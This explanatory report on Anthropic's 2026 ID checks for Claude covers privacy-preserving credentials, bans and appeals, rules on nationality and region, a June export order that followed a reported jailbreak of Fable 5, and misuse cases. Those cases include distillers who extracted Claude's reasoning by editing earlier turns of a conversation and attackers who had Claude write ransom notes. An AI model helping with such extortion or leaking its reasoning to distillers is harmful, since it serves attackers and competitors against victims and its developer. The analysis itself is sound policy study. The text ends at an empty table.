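The website receives the codes for the name and birth date, but the random numbers prevent it from working out either one. Without those numbers, a computer could quickly calculate the code for each of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and see which one was in the list.

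The signed list is the same each time, so two websites that compared their records could tell that they had seen the same licence, even if neither had learned a name. Issuers can reduce this risk by giving the phone a batch of licences with different random numbers and keys, so it can use a new one for each website.

Anthropic does not accept mobile licences for its identity check, and gave no reason in either the April or the late August version of its help page. Mobile ID World's headline *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* refers to a check that people complete on a phone, though readers could easily take it to mean that Anthropic accepts digital IDs.

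One possible reason is that Persona's check works from photographs, and a photo of a licence on a phone screen contains none of the signed data, so it is hardly better than a screenshot. Anthropic and Persona would need a way to receive that data directly. Many countries also issue no mobile licences, so Anthropic would still need to check physical IDs for most of the world.

Security is a less convincing reason. Forging a government's digital signature without its secret key is practically impossible, whereas most of the document checks DHS tested in 2025 accepted too many fakes. A mobile licence that Anthropic received through the proper channel would probably be better evidence than a photographed one. Anthropic already lets Yoti accept digital credentials for the age check, so it has no general objection to them.

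### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof reveals less than a mobile licence. It proves a statement is true without revealing anything else, not even a signed list that websites could compare.

A method published by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr in 1989 shows the principle. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Anna has a secret number, 7. She publishes 2⁷, which is 128 and leaves a remainder of 13. She now wants to prove that she knows the secret behind 13 without giving it away:

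1. Anna picks a random number, 4, and keeps it to herself. She sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The checker picks a random challenge, 3.
3. Anna calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 3.
4. The checker calculates 2³ = 8, and then 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The two agree, so the checker accepts.

The results agree because both equal 2 raised to the power 4 + 3 × 7. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for one challenge in advance, but would fail on any of the other ten. The checker sees only the answer 3, and can't work out the 7 from it without knowing Anna's random number. With numbers this small, the checker could try every possible secret. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge or searching for the secret is impractical.

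A proof about a licence applies the same idea to a longer statement. On 5 December 2026, the statement might be: "I have a licence signed by the State of California, the birth date on it is no later than 5 December 2008, and this phone holds the matching key." Software turns each part into equations, and the phone proves that it has values that solve them. The website can check that the whole statement is true without receiving the birth date, the licence number or the signature.

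This no longer takes special equipment. Google researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat reported in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone could produce such a proof for a standard mobile licence in 1.2 seconds. Their method works with a type of signature that issuers already use, so governments would not have to replace the licences.

The proof is only as reliable as the document and phone behind it. A teenager who can unlock a parent's phone could pass as over 18, just as they could with a borrowed ID card.

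### Personhood credentials

Anthropic may also want to know whether one person is running many accounts, or whether a banned user has come back. It can find this out from a passport, because the number identifies the holder, but it can also use a credential that doesn't reveal a name.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed such a credential in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them one credential. The person can then use it on different websites, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link those uses.

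The phone can do this by combining the credential's secret key with the name of the website to calculate a pseudonym. The same key and the same website always give the same result:

| Person | Website | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Claude | K81F |
| Anna, opening a second account | Claude | K81F |
| Anna | ChatGPT | 7QX2 |
| Ben | Claude | M30D |

Anthropic would see the pseudonym K81F twice and know that one person had opened both accounts. If it banned K81F, Anna could not return with a new email address. Anthropic would not know her name, and OpenAI could not tell that 7QX2 was the same person as K81F. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the phone had calculated the pseudonym from a genuine credential.

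The scheme depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential. If several countries or companies issue them, someone might collect one from each, and a website would have to decide how many issuers to trust. People could also sell or rent out their credentials. Each credential supports only one account on a given website, which limits the damage but does not stop the trade. Issuers would also need a way to replace lost credentials without letting a banned user open a new account.

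Someone may still have to examine a person's passport before issuing them a personhood credential, but this happens only once and doesn't have to involve the AI company. In 2026 there was still no such credential that most Claude users could be expected to have, so Anthropic could not readily replace its check with one.

### The EU's identity wallet in December 2026

The EU is building the largest public system of this kind. A regulation adopted in 2024 gives each member state until 24 December 2026 to offer its residents at least one European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for identity data and other official documents.

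The wallet must let people disclose selected facts instead of a whole document. The regulation encourages but does not require member states to include zero-knowledge proofs. A company that wants to use the wallet has to register and declare which data it intends to request, and it may not ask for more. It also has to accept a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user. This rule could be a problem for Anthropic if the law does not require its ID checks.

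The deadline applies only to governments. Banks, telecoms companies and some other businesses that must use strong authentication have until late December 2027 to accept the wallet. The largest online platforms must also accept it when a user asks to log in with it. Anthropic would have no general duty to accept it unless it fell into one of these groups.

Residents do not have to use the wallet, and most people outside the EU will not have one. For some years, it could at best be an alternative to photographing a passport.

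### Which purposes need a full ID

The least intrusive method depends on what Anthropic wants to find out:

| Purpose | Fact needed | Method that reveals least | Does Anthropic need a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out minors | Over 18 | Face estimate, mobile licence or zero-knowledge proof | No |
| One account per person | No existing account or earlier ban | Personhood credential | No |
| Applying a nationality rule | Citizenship | That single fact from an EU wallet, or a proof made from a passport's chip | No |
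| Approving security researchers | The applicant is the person named in the evidence | Full ID | Yes |
| Helping investigators | Who used the account | Full ID, kept sealed until needed | Only in serious cases |

Anthropic's published rules generally do not depend on nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the November rules as excluding people and businesses in unsupported areas, and companies abroad that are controlled from those areas. A passport shows citizenship, which is poor evidence of where somebody lives. A Russian passport holder may have lived in New Zealand for ten years, and a French one may live in Moscow. Connection and payment data, much of which Anthropic already has, would be better evidence of location. To check ownership, Anthropic would need company records, since a director's passport doesn't show who owns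 the shares.

Anthropic has the strongest case for requiring a full ID in its cybersecurity programme, because the ID ties an applicant to certificates or past work, and applicants are asking for something that the wrong person could use to do serious damage.

Investigations can justify recording a name, but Anthropic doesn't have to see it from the start. Persona could send Anthropic only a pass result and a pseudonym, and keep the document sealed unless a court ordered its release or Anthropic documented a serious threat. Anthropic would respond somewhat more slowly in an emergency and might miss connections that a name would have revealed. But a wrongly flagged user would not have to reveal their name to the company that holds their conversations. Persona already keeps the images outside Anthropic's systems, so the main change would be who can open the records and when.

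The case for requiring a full ID is weakest when Anthropic only suspects that an account is a duplicate or that no real person is behind it. A passport may still be the most practical evidence in many countries, because few people have a suitable digital credential yet. But Anthropic could accept a mobile licence from those who have one, and delete the images and the face template as soon as the appeal period ends. If it needed to recognise the same person later, it could keep a code made by scrambling the document number with a secret key. A thief would have little use for the code without the key.

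## Bans after a check, appeals and nationality

A user who completes a check may keep the account, get another attempt or lose the account. People who pass have little reason to write about it, so most public reports come from users who lost access. Anthropic expected some users to be banned after a check, and its help page on identity verification has included the question "Why did my account get banned after verification?" since April.

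### Reasons for a ban

Anthropic can ban someone for how or where they used Claude, even after Persona's software has confirmed their identity. Anthropic does not list a failed check as a reason for a ban.

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons why it might ban an account after verification:

- repeated violations of its usage policy;
- creation of the account from an unsupported location;
- violations of its terms of service;
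- use by someone under 18.

Being under 18 is the only reason for a ban that an ID can prove directly, because it gives the user's birth date. An ID may hint at where the user lives, but it shows nothing about how they used Claude.

The location-based reason for a ban concerns where the user created the account. Read literally, it would apply to someone who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Georgia, even if they had used Claude only from there since. Anthropic has not said whether it makes exceptions for such cases.

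By late August, Anthropic had cut the list to repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service, introduced by the word "including". Location and age were still grounds for a ban, since the Anthropic consumer terms require users to follow the policy on supported regions. But the verification page did not mention location in October, when it had become the main complaint.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 12 November, allows the company to act without proof. If it suspects that users "may have violated" the rules, it may warn them or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It does not explain when a suspicion justifies a ban instead of a warning.

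### How an appeal works

To appeal a ban, a user logs in to Claude with the banned account and fills out a form. The Safeguards team, which enforces Anthropic's policies, then investigates why the company disabled the account. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no deadline for a decision.

Banned users on the Free, Pro and Max plans can export their data from the same screen or delete their account. The export may be incomplete, depending on which rule Anthropic thinks the user broke. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while its members' accounts remain in good standing. A member can then request a review of the organisation.

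Anthropic does not list the evidence that would help an appeal, which matters most in disputes about location. A visa, a lease or a local payslip would help show where someone lives, but an ordinary check collects none of these. The Safeguards team can open the ID and selfie on Persona's platform, which would help if the software had misread a document, but would help little if Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correctly read Russian passport.

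### How often appeals succeed

The latest figures, which Anthropic (2026) published on its Transparency Hub in July, cover the first half of 2026. The Anthropic report for the previous half-year allows a comparison:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
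| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. If it checks only a small number of users, as it says, nearly all of these bans must have happened without an ID check. Even if it had checked 20,000 people by the end of June and banned them all, they would make up less than 0.2% of the bans in that period.

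The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct mistakes. The percentages are approximate because some appeals may have concerned bans from the previous half-year.

The figures don't show how many bans were wrong. The holders of more than 96% of banned accounts didn't appeal. Many of them were probably running fake accounts in bulk and had no grounds to appeal, but some honest users may have given up. The 10.6% may not hold for people banned after an ID check, because Anthropic doesn't report their appeals separately. The figures also stop in June, before the complaints from Russian and Chinese passport holders.

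### Supported regions and company ownership

Claude's app is available only to customers "physically located" in a supported region, according to an Anthropic help page. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong are not supported. Someone who lives in Germany therefore breaks the rule by using Claude on a trip to Moscow, whatever their nationality.

Companies face a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred organisations controlled from places where Anthropic does not offer Claude, wherever they operate. This covers, for example, any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

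Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. A subsidiary in another country may be just as exposed, because its parent company still has to obey. Anthropic also wanted to stop companies from using Claude's outputs to train competing models.

An example shows why "directly or indirectly" matters. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of an Irish holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the Singapore firm, but it controls the Irish company, which controls the Singapore firm. Anthropic has not explained how it calculates an indirect stake, but its general test is control, so the Singapore firm would very probably be ineligible.

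The rules also exclude employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if they work abroad, as Meduza explained in November. For example, a programmer in Armenia who works remotely for a Moscow company is not allowed to use Claude, even though Armenia is a supported country.

In Meduza's summary, the rule on owners covers people as well as organisations from an unsupported region. It is unclear whether a Russian citizen who has lived in Berlin for ten years and owns a German startup counts as "from" Russia. Anthropic's 2025 announcement gave companies headquartered in unsupported regions as its example and did not discuss individual owners.

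Ownership rules are hard to enforce. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* described a Financial Times investigation that found Chinese companies using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers. Ant, the Chinese financial technology group, reportedly gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. An ID check on the accounts' administrator would not have revealed this arrangement.

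### What each kind of evidence can show

Anthropic's rules depend on where a user is and who controls the company they work for. A document check mostly produces other information:

| Evidence | Where the user is now | Where the user lives | Citizenship | Who controls the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | No | Hardly at all | Yes, though someone may have a second one | No |
| Driving licence | No | Fairly well, if it is recent | Usually not | No |
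| Payment card | No | Partly, from the bank's country and the billing address | No | No, though a company card may name the employer |
| IP address | Yes, unless the user hides it | Only as a pattern over weeks or months | No | No, though an office network may identify the employer |

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and databases can usually match it to a country. A user can hide it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends the traffic through a server somewhere else, so that Anthropic sees the server's address instead. Anthropic may still notice that the address belongs to a data centre rather than a home, or that the same account appears to connect from Finland in the morning and Brazil in the afternoon.

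No single piece of evidence proves where someone lives, so Anthropic would have to combine several. A Russian passport hardly weakens the case that someone lives in New Zealand if they connect from Auckland every day, pay with a New Zealand bank card and have a New Zealand driving licence. The passport is more informative for someone who always connects through rented servers and pays with a prepaid card, because there is little other evidence.

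### The export order of June 2026

Citizenship formally decided access to Claude's strongest models for 18 days in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

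The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if that person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. DW reported that The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" because it could keep even Anthropic's employees in Canada or Britain from using the models.

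Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the US order. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The government relaxed the order in two steps, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). On 26 June it let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases, and disclose any malicious activity involving the models. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

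Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations and would work with the government on access for others, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

### Whether the order caused the ID checks

Techzine suggested in June that Anthropic might have changed its privacy policy to make the two models available again. The dates are strong evidence against this:

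| Date in 2026 | Identity checks | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Anthropic publishes the help page | |
| 8 June | Anthropic publishes the new privacy policy | |
| 9 June | | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | | The government orders the suspension |
| 17 June | Anthropic revises the help page | |
| 30 June | | The government lifts the controls |
| 8 July | The new privacy policy takes effect | |

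Anthropic announced the checks 60 days before the order and published the new policy four days before it, so the order cannot have caused either. The policy took effect eight days after the controls ended, too late to help restore access.

The help page revision of 17 June came after the order, but Diffchecker's comparison shows that its only substantive change was to the instructions for appeals.

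There is no public evidence that Anthropic expected an order and prepared for one, though it might have. Anthropic also kept accepting driving licences, which rarely show citizenship.

A weaker claim is more plausible. The order may have convinced Anthropic that it needed to know more about its customers, which could help explain why it had added business verification by late August. Knowing who its users are would also make it easier for the company to keep its promise to report malicious use. But Baran's account of the June agreement does not mention ID checks as a condition, and the company has not connected the two.

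### Whether ID checks could have allowed a narrower shutdown

Anthropic already had a working ID check in June, so it could in principle have turned the models off for everyone and then readmitted people who proved they were American. But the order took effect immediately, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user.

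The first problem would have been which document to accept. A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans don't have one, and their driving licences would usually not be enough. Permanent residents would have needed separate treatment, because American export rules normally treat them like citizens but their own passports show only that they are foreign. Anthropic did not say whether the order made the usual exception for them.

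Business customers would have been much harder to check. A software company may use one account on Anthropic's developer platform to serve thousands of its own customers. Checking the account administrator's passport would not show those customers' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control indirect use, including automated tools that send requests to a restricted model. Anthropic would have had to rely on each business customer to check its own staff and users.

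Wrongly admitting a user is an ordinary nuisance in a fraud check, but under an export order it could violate federal law. Someone could also verify an account with an American passport and then lend the account to a foreign colleague. Anthropic would therefore have needed more than a single document check at the start.

A narrower shutdown was probably possible for some individual subscribers and for organisations that already knew their employees' nationality. It would not have helped most customers within 18 days, and it would have meant collecting passports on a scale Anthropic had told users it did not intend. When the government partially reopened access on 26 June, it did so through approved organisations and did not require a nationality check on the general public.

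### Bans in unsupported regions in early October

The first wave of complaints in October came from people inside Russia, whose bans had little to do with passports. The Moscow Times reported that they began losing their accounts on 1 October and that Anthropic's letters referred to suspicious signals. Those banned included the head of e-commerce at Yandex, the Russian internet company, and a user who had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a virtual server in Helsinki. South China Morning Post reported similar bans on VPN users in Hong Kong.

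These people were using Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, so Anthropic could have banned them under its location rule without seeing any document. The Helsinki case suggests that Anthropic looked at more than the country of the IP address, since Finland is a supported country.

An earlier wave came in May, when Anthropic reportedly blocked several hundred Russian accounts. A Russian AI consultant suggested at the time that Anthropic's systems were reacting to users whose VPNs kept changing their apparent location. The consultant was guessing from outside the company, but Anthropic could easily detect such changes.

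### Russian passports in supported countries

The complaints that Meduza reported on 29 October are harder to explain, because some came from people in countries where Claude is available. A Russian citizen wrote on Reddit that he was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used Claude for work and personal projects. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport for foreign travel. He lost his account immediately, without explanation, two days after Anthropic had charged him for his subscription.

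Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia gave similar accounts. One in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The team did not say in the letter what he had done wrong. Another user could still export his data, but his appeal to get his account back failed.

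Meduza added that the bans affected people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. The New Zealand subscriber partly fits this description, since he had a temporary visa but not permanent residence. The lack of a residence permit may be important, or it may only be something that the few people who complained had in common.

All this evidence comes from users. Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans, and noted that nobody had authenticated the letter from Georgia. The users may be truthful about what happened but wrong about the reason, because they can't see what else Anthropic knew about their accounts.

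### Chinese passports

Chinese passport holders had mixed results. Meduza found that some had passed the check. EconoTimes reported two cases in November of users who passed but later lost access. One subscriber's Chinese passport passed the review, but Anthropic later withdrew access. The other user passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others said they were still using Claude after showing a Chinese passport.

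The second review took place on the day the updated usage policy took effect. Anthropic had said in October, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), that most of the changes clarified existing rules, but it may have begun to enforce those rules more strictly around the time the policy took effect. Several users reported new ID prompts on 11 November, some after paying for Claude for a year or longer.

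EconoTimes also reported that some users who had to show a second ID could not change the document type they had selected, and that support pages kept redirecting them. These users might have a local driving licence that could prove where they live but be unable to submit it.

### The estimate that 90% of Russian accounts faced restrictions

At the end of November, Russian media reported that up to 90% of active Claude accounts in Russia had faced restrictions. Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian AI company MWS AI, gave the figure to the state news agency TASS. According to Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026), he and his colleagues drew on information from people in the industry, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers.

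Kopylov's 90% figure is a rough estimate. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it or answer a survey than people who notice no change, which would push the figure up. Life.ru did not say how many people were surveyed. Kopylov also counted everything from a request for ID to a complete block, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic banned 90% of the accounts.

He also estimated that fewer than 5% of the users who got a document check passed it. The estimate covers only people living in Russia, where nobody is supposed to use Claude, so one would expect a very low pass rate even if Anthropic ignored citizenship completely. It is therefore weak evidence that Russian passports themselves cause people to fail, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about the subscriber in New Zealand.

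### Rival explanations for the bans

Anthropic does not appear to have explained the bans publicly by early December. EconoTimes noted that, as of 12 November, the company had not published how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed. Anthropic's published rules do not mention citizenship, so there are several possible explanations for the bans.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic automatically bans anyone who uploads a Russian passport. This would account for why the bans came so quickly and why users in three countries told such similar stories. But it doesn't fit the Chinese cases well, because some Chinese passports passed even though China is also unsupported. Anthropic would have to be treating Russians more harshly than Chinese citizens, which is possible but would be odd, given that its 2025 announcement was mainly about China.

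Anthropic may instead be treating the passport as evidence of where someone lives. Most people with Russian passports live in Russia, so without much other information, assuming that the user does too would usually be correct, but it would be wrong for emigrants. A residence permit or local licence might correct the mistake, which would fit what Meduza reported about permits. However, Anthropic doesn't list residence permits among its examples of acceptable ID, and a newly arrived emigrant may have only a passport. For that person, the effect would be much the same as a ban on Russian citizens.

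The account's history could also explain a ban. The New Zealand subscriber may have opened his account before he left Russia, or used it on a visit home. Neither he nor the others are known to have done so, but it would violate the rules Anthropic published in April. Some of the people in Georgia and Armenia may work for Russian companies, which would make them ineligible wherever they live. A passport doesn't show where an account was used or who its holder works for, so in such cases it would at most have confirmed what Anthropic already suspected.

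The letter from Georgia weakly supports this explanation. If staff did review the signals and the ban came moments after the upload, they had probably done most of the review before they saw the passport. But the letters people inside Russia received at the start of October also mentioned suspicious signals, so Anthropic may send everyone much the same text.

The cause could also be technical. If Anthropic had excluded Russian passports from the documents it accepts, Persona's software could report the upload as a failed fraud check, and an automatic rule might then close the account. But Anthropic says on its help page that users can try again after a failed check, so an automatic closure would probably be a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system.

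The complaints aren't enough to distinguish these explanations because they leave out the people who passed. Suppose Anthropic bans 60% of the suspicious accounts it checks, whatever passport the user shows. If 300 of the users have Russian passports, 180 of them will lose their accounts right after the upload. If one in ten of those writes about it, there will be 18 posts about bans after showing a Russian passport, though nationality played no part. If Anthropic instead banned all 300 because of their nationality, there would be 30 posts, and a reader who saw only the posts couldn't tell which had happened.

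The most likely explanation for the bans is some combination of signals from before the check and a passport that Anthropic took as a sign of residence. That would explain both why the Chinese users passed and why the emigrants were banned. A blanket rule against Russian passports is less likely, but nothing published so far rules it out. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how often it bans Russian citizens in supported countries after a check, compared with other users whose accounts had raised similar suspicions.

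## Which kinds of misuse an ID check can prevent

Anthropic's clearest explanation of when it demands ID is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), one of its threat reports on misuse of Claude that it has detected. According to the report, Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity if there are signs that they are reselling access to Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans the accounts of those who fail to do so. Its help page doesn't mention these bans.

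### Four ways a check could work

An ID check could make extra accounts more expensive, keep banned people from coming back, deter people who don't want to be named, and give investigators a lead. Each of these effects depends on conditions that often don't hold.

An ID check makes extra accounts more expensive only if each one needs a separate identity. If one passport could verify fifty accounts, someone running a network of accounts would have to pay for only one passport. Anthropic has not published a limit on how many accounts one person can verify, though OpenAI has.

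An ID check can keep a banned person out only if Anthropic recognises them, for example from a document number it kept after an earlier check. It has no such record for nearly all the people it bans, because it never asked them for ID. The check also can't stop a returning user who isn't asked for ID on their new account.

An ID check can deter people who have something to lose. A student who fears prosecution may hesitate to write malware from an account in their own name, but an intelligence officer acting on their government's orders has much less reason to worry. The check also can't deter misuse that happens before the user knows about it.

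A name from an ID check helps investigators if the person who passed the check also misused the account and lives somewhere the police will act. Otherwise, investigators may pursue the wrong person, or identify the culprit but be unable to do anything.

### What a working account costs

Suppose someone who runs a network pays *a* for each account and *d* for an identity to verify it with. If the chance of passing is *p*, they need 1/*p* attempts on average to get one working account, so each working account costs:

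(a + d) / p

In an invented example, an account costs $5, an identity costs $50 and each attempt has a 0.5 chance of passing the check. If every failed attempt uses up both the account and the identity, the operator needs two attempts on average, at $55 each. A working account then costs $110, compared with $5 if there were no checks.

Three of the network sizes below come from Anthropic's reports, but the prices are invented:

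| Working accounts needed | Cost without checks | Cost if every account is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $110 |
| 29 (a fake-news operation in Bangladesh) | $145 | $3,190 |
| 3,500 (Alibaba's distillation campaign at its peak) | $17,500 | $385,000 |
| 20,000 (a network that resold access to Claude) | $100,000 | $2.2 million |

The price rises 22-fold in every row, but the extra $105 means little to a lone attacker. One Russian-speaking group in the September report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data it had stolen from a single victim. A lone attacker willing to use their own passport doesn't have to pay for an identity at all. A large network has to pay the higher price for each of its thousands of accounts, and again to replace any that Anthropic bans.

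The example also assumes that Anthropic checks every account, whereas the company says it checks only a few users. If only some of a network's accounts get a prompt, the operator can treat those as lost and replace them, as they would after a ban. With the same prices, the cheapest way to get a working account would then cost:

| Share of the network's accounts that get a prompt | Cost of a working account |
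|---|---|
| 10% | $5.56 |
| 50% | $10 |
| 90% | $50 |
| 100% | $110 |

On these figures, the network should pay for an identity only if more than 95% of the accounts are asked for ID. Below that share, a check costs the network no more than a ban would.

The main advantage of a selective check over a ban is that fewer honest users lose their accounts. Suppose Anthropic flags 100 accounts, of which 70 belong to a network and 30 to honest people. A ban would remove all 100. If Anthropic asks for ID instead and 27 of the honest users pass, it wrongly removes only three people, and the network still loses most or all of its accounts. Anthropic can therefore act on weaker suspicions than it would need for a ban, and so catch more of the network.

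### Fraudulent accounts used for distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Distillation involves the largest known networks of accounts of any misuse, so a higher price per account should matter most here.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies got access through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's developer platform and other companies'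 cloud services, so an ID check limited to the consumer plans would have missed most of it.

Anthropic said at the time that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It announced the ID checks seven weeks later.

The campaigns in the September report were larger:

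| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

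Four of these five campaigns took place after Anthropic introduced the ID checks. The company has not said how many of the accounts involved were asked for ID, so the campaigns aren't a fair test of whether the checks work. But as Anthropic was using them by the summer, the checks had not stopped large networks from operating.

Alibaba's campaign also shows how easily a network can replace banned accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. Even if an account lasted only ten days, the extra $105 per account from the cost example would add little more than one cent to each exchange. A company of Alibaba's size could probably afford that, though finding thousands of usable identities might be harder.

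Some companies don't need many accounts of their own. SenseTime bought conversation records from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. Anthropic also found that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Business verification might not expose this, since the shell company may be properly registered.

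The biggest reduction in distillation that Anthropic has reported seems to have come from technical changes. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, which the model produces before it answers. The figure measures how much reasoning distillers extracted, not how many fraudulent accounts disappeared.

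Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of these technical measures. Distillers could get Claude to reveal its reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation. On several models, new developer accounts can no longer make such changes, and on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the restriction covers every developer account. The restriction does not depend on the account holder's identity, so it requires no ID check.

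### Intrusions and extortion

People who break into computer systems often need far fewer accounts than distillers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts with enough detail to study, so the sample may not be typical of all cyber misuse.

About 80% of these accounts misused the programming tool Claude Code. People can use it with either a consumer subscription or a developer account, so the figure doesn't show which of the two these users had. Guru and colleagues also found that attackers posed about the same risk whether they used the chat app, the programming tool or the developer platform. An ID check limited to one product would therefore miss equally dangerous users of the others.

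An attacker can stand to gain far more than the $105 an identity costs. In a 2025 extortion campaign, the attacker had Claude study victims' stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, and then write the ransom notes, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). The price of an identity would not deter someone like this, though having to give a real name might.

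An ID check can do almost nothing to stop someone from using a stolen API key, the secret code that lets a program use somebody's developer account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and got into the systems of at least 14 of their 42 targets. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data, used a victim's key for about three weeks.

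The owner of a stolen key may be an honest customer who would pass any ID check. If the owner had already verified their identity, investigators would find the victim's name in the ID record instead of the attacker's. Customers can reduce this risk by protecting their keys, and Anthropic can look for sudden changes in how a key is used.

State-backed attackers are also hard to deter. Anthropic linked one operation against Ukrainian and European governments to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. Russia is unlikely to prosecute people for working on its behalf, even if Anthropic knows their names.

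Anthropic can also often find out who is behind an account without an ID. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers using technical data attached to their requests. It identified two members of a Chinese espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. People working for Iranian propaganda bodies had registered with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and jobs to Claude. An ID would help most when users are careful about what they reveal, but those users are also the least likely to hand over their own passports.

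### Fraud, propaganda and resale

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported several cases of fraud, including a store for stolen payment cards, a bot that wrote messages for romance scams, and services that used AI to create synthetic identities. If these identity services become cheaper, the identity in the example above will cost less. One group in the 2026 report was already producing verified accounts in bulk at exchanges and online marketplaces, despite those companies' identity checks.

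Checking the account holder would have had very different effects in the cases that Anthropic described in 2026:

| Case | How people got access to Claude | What an ID check could have done |
|---|---|---|
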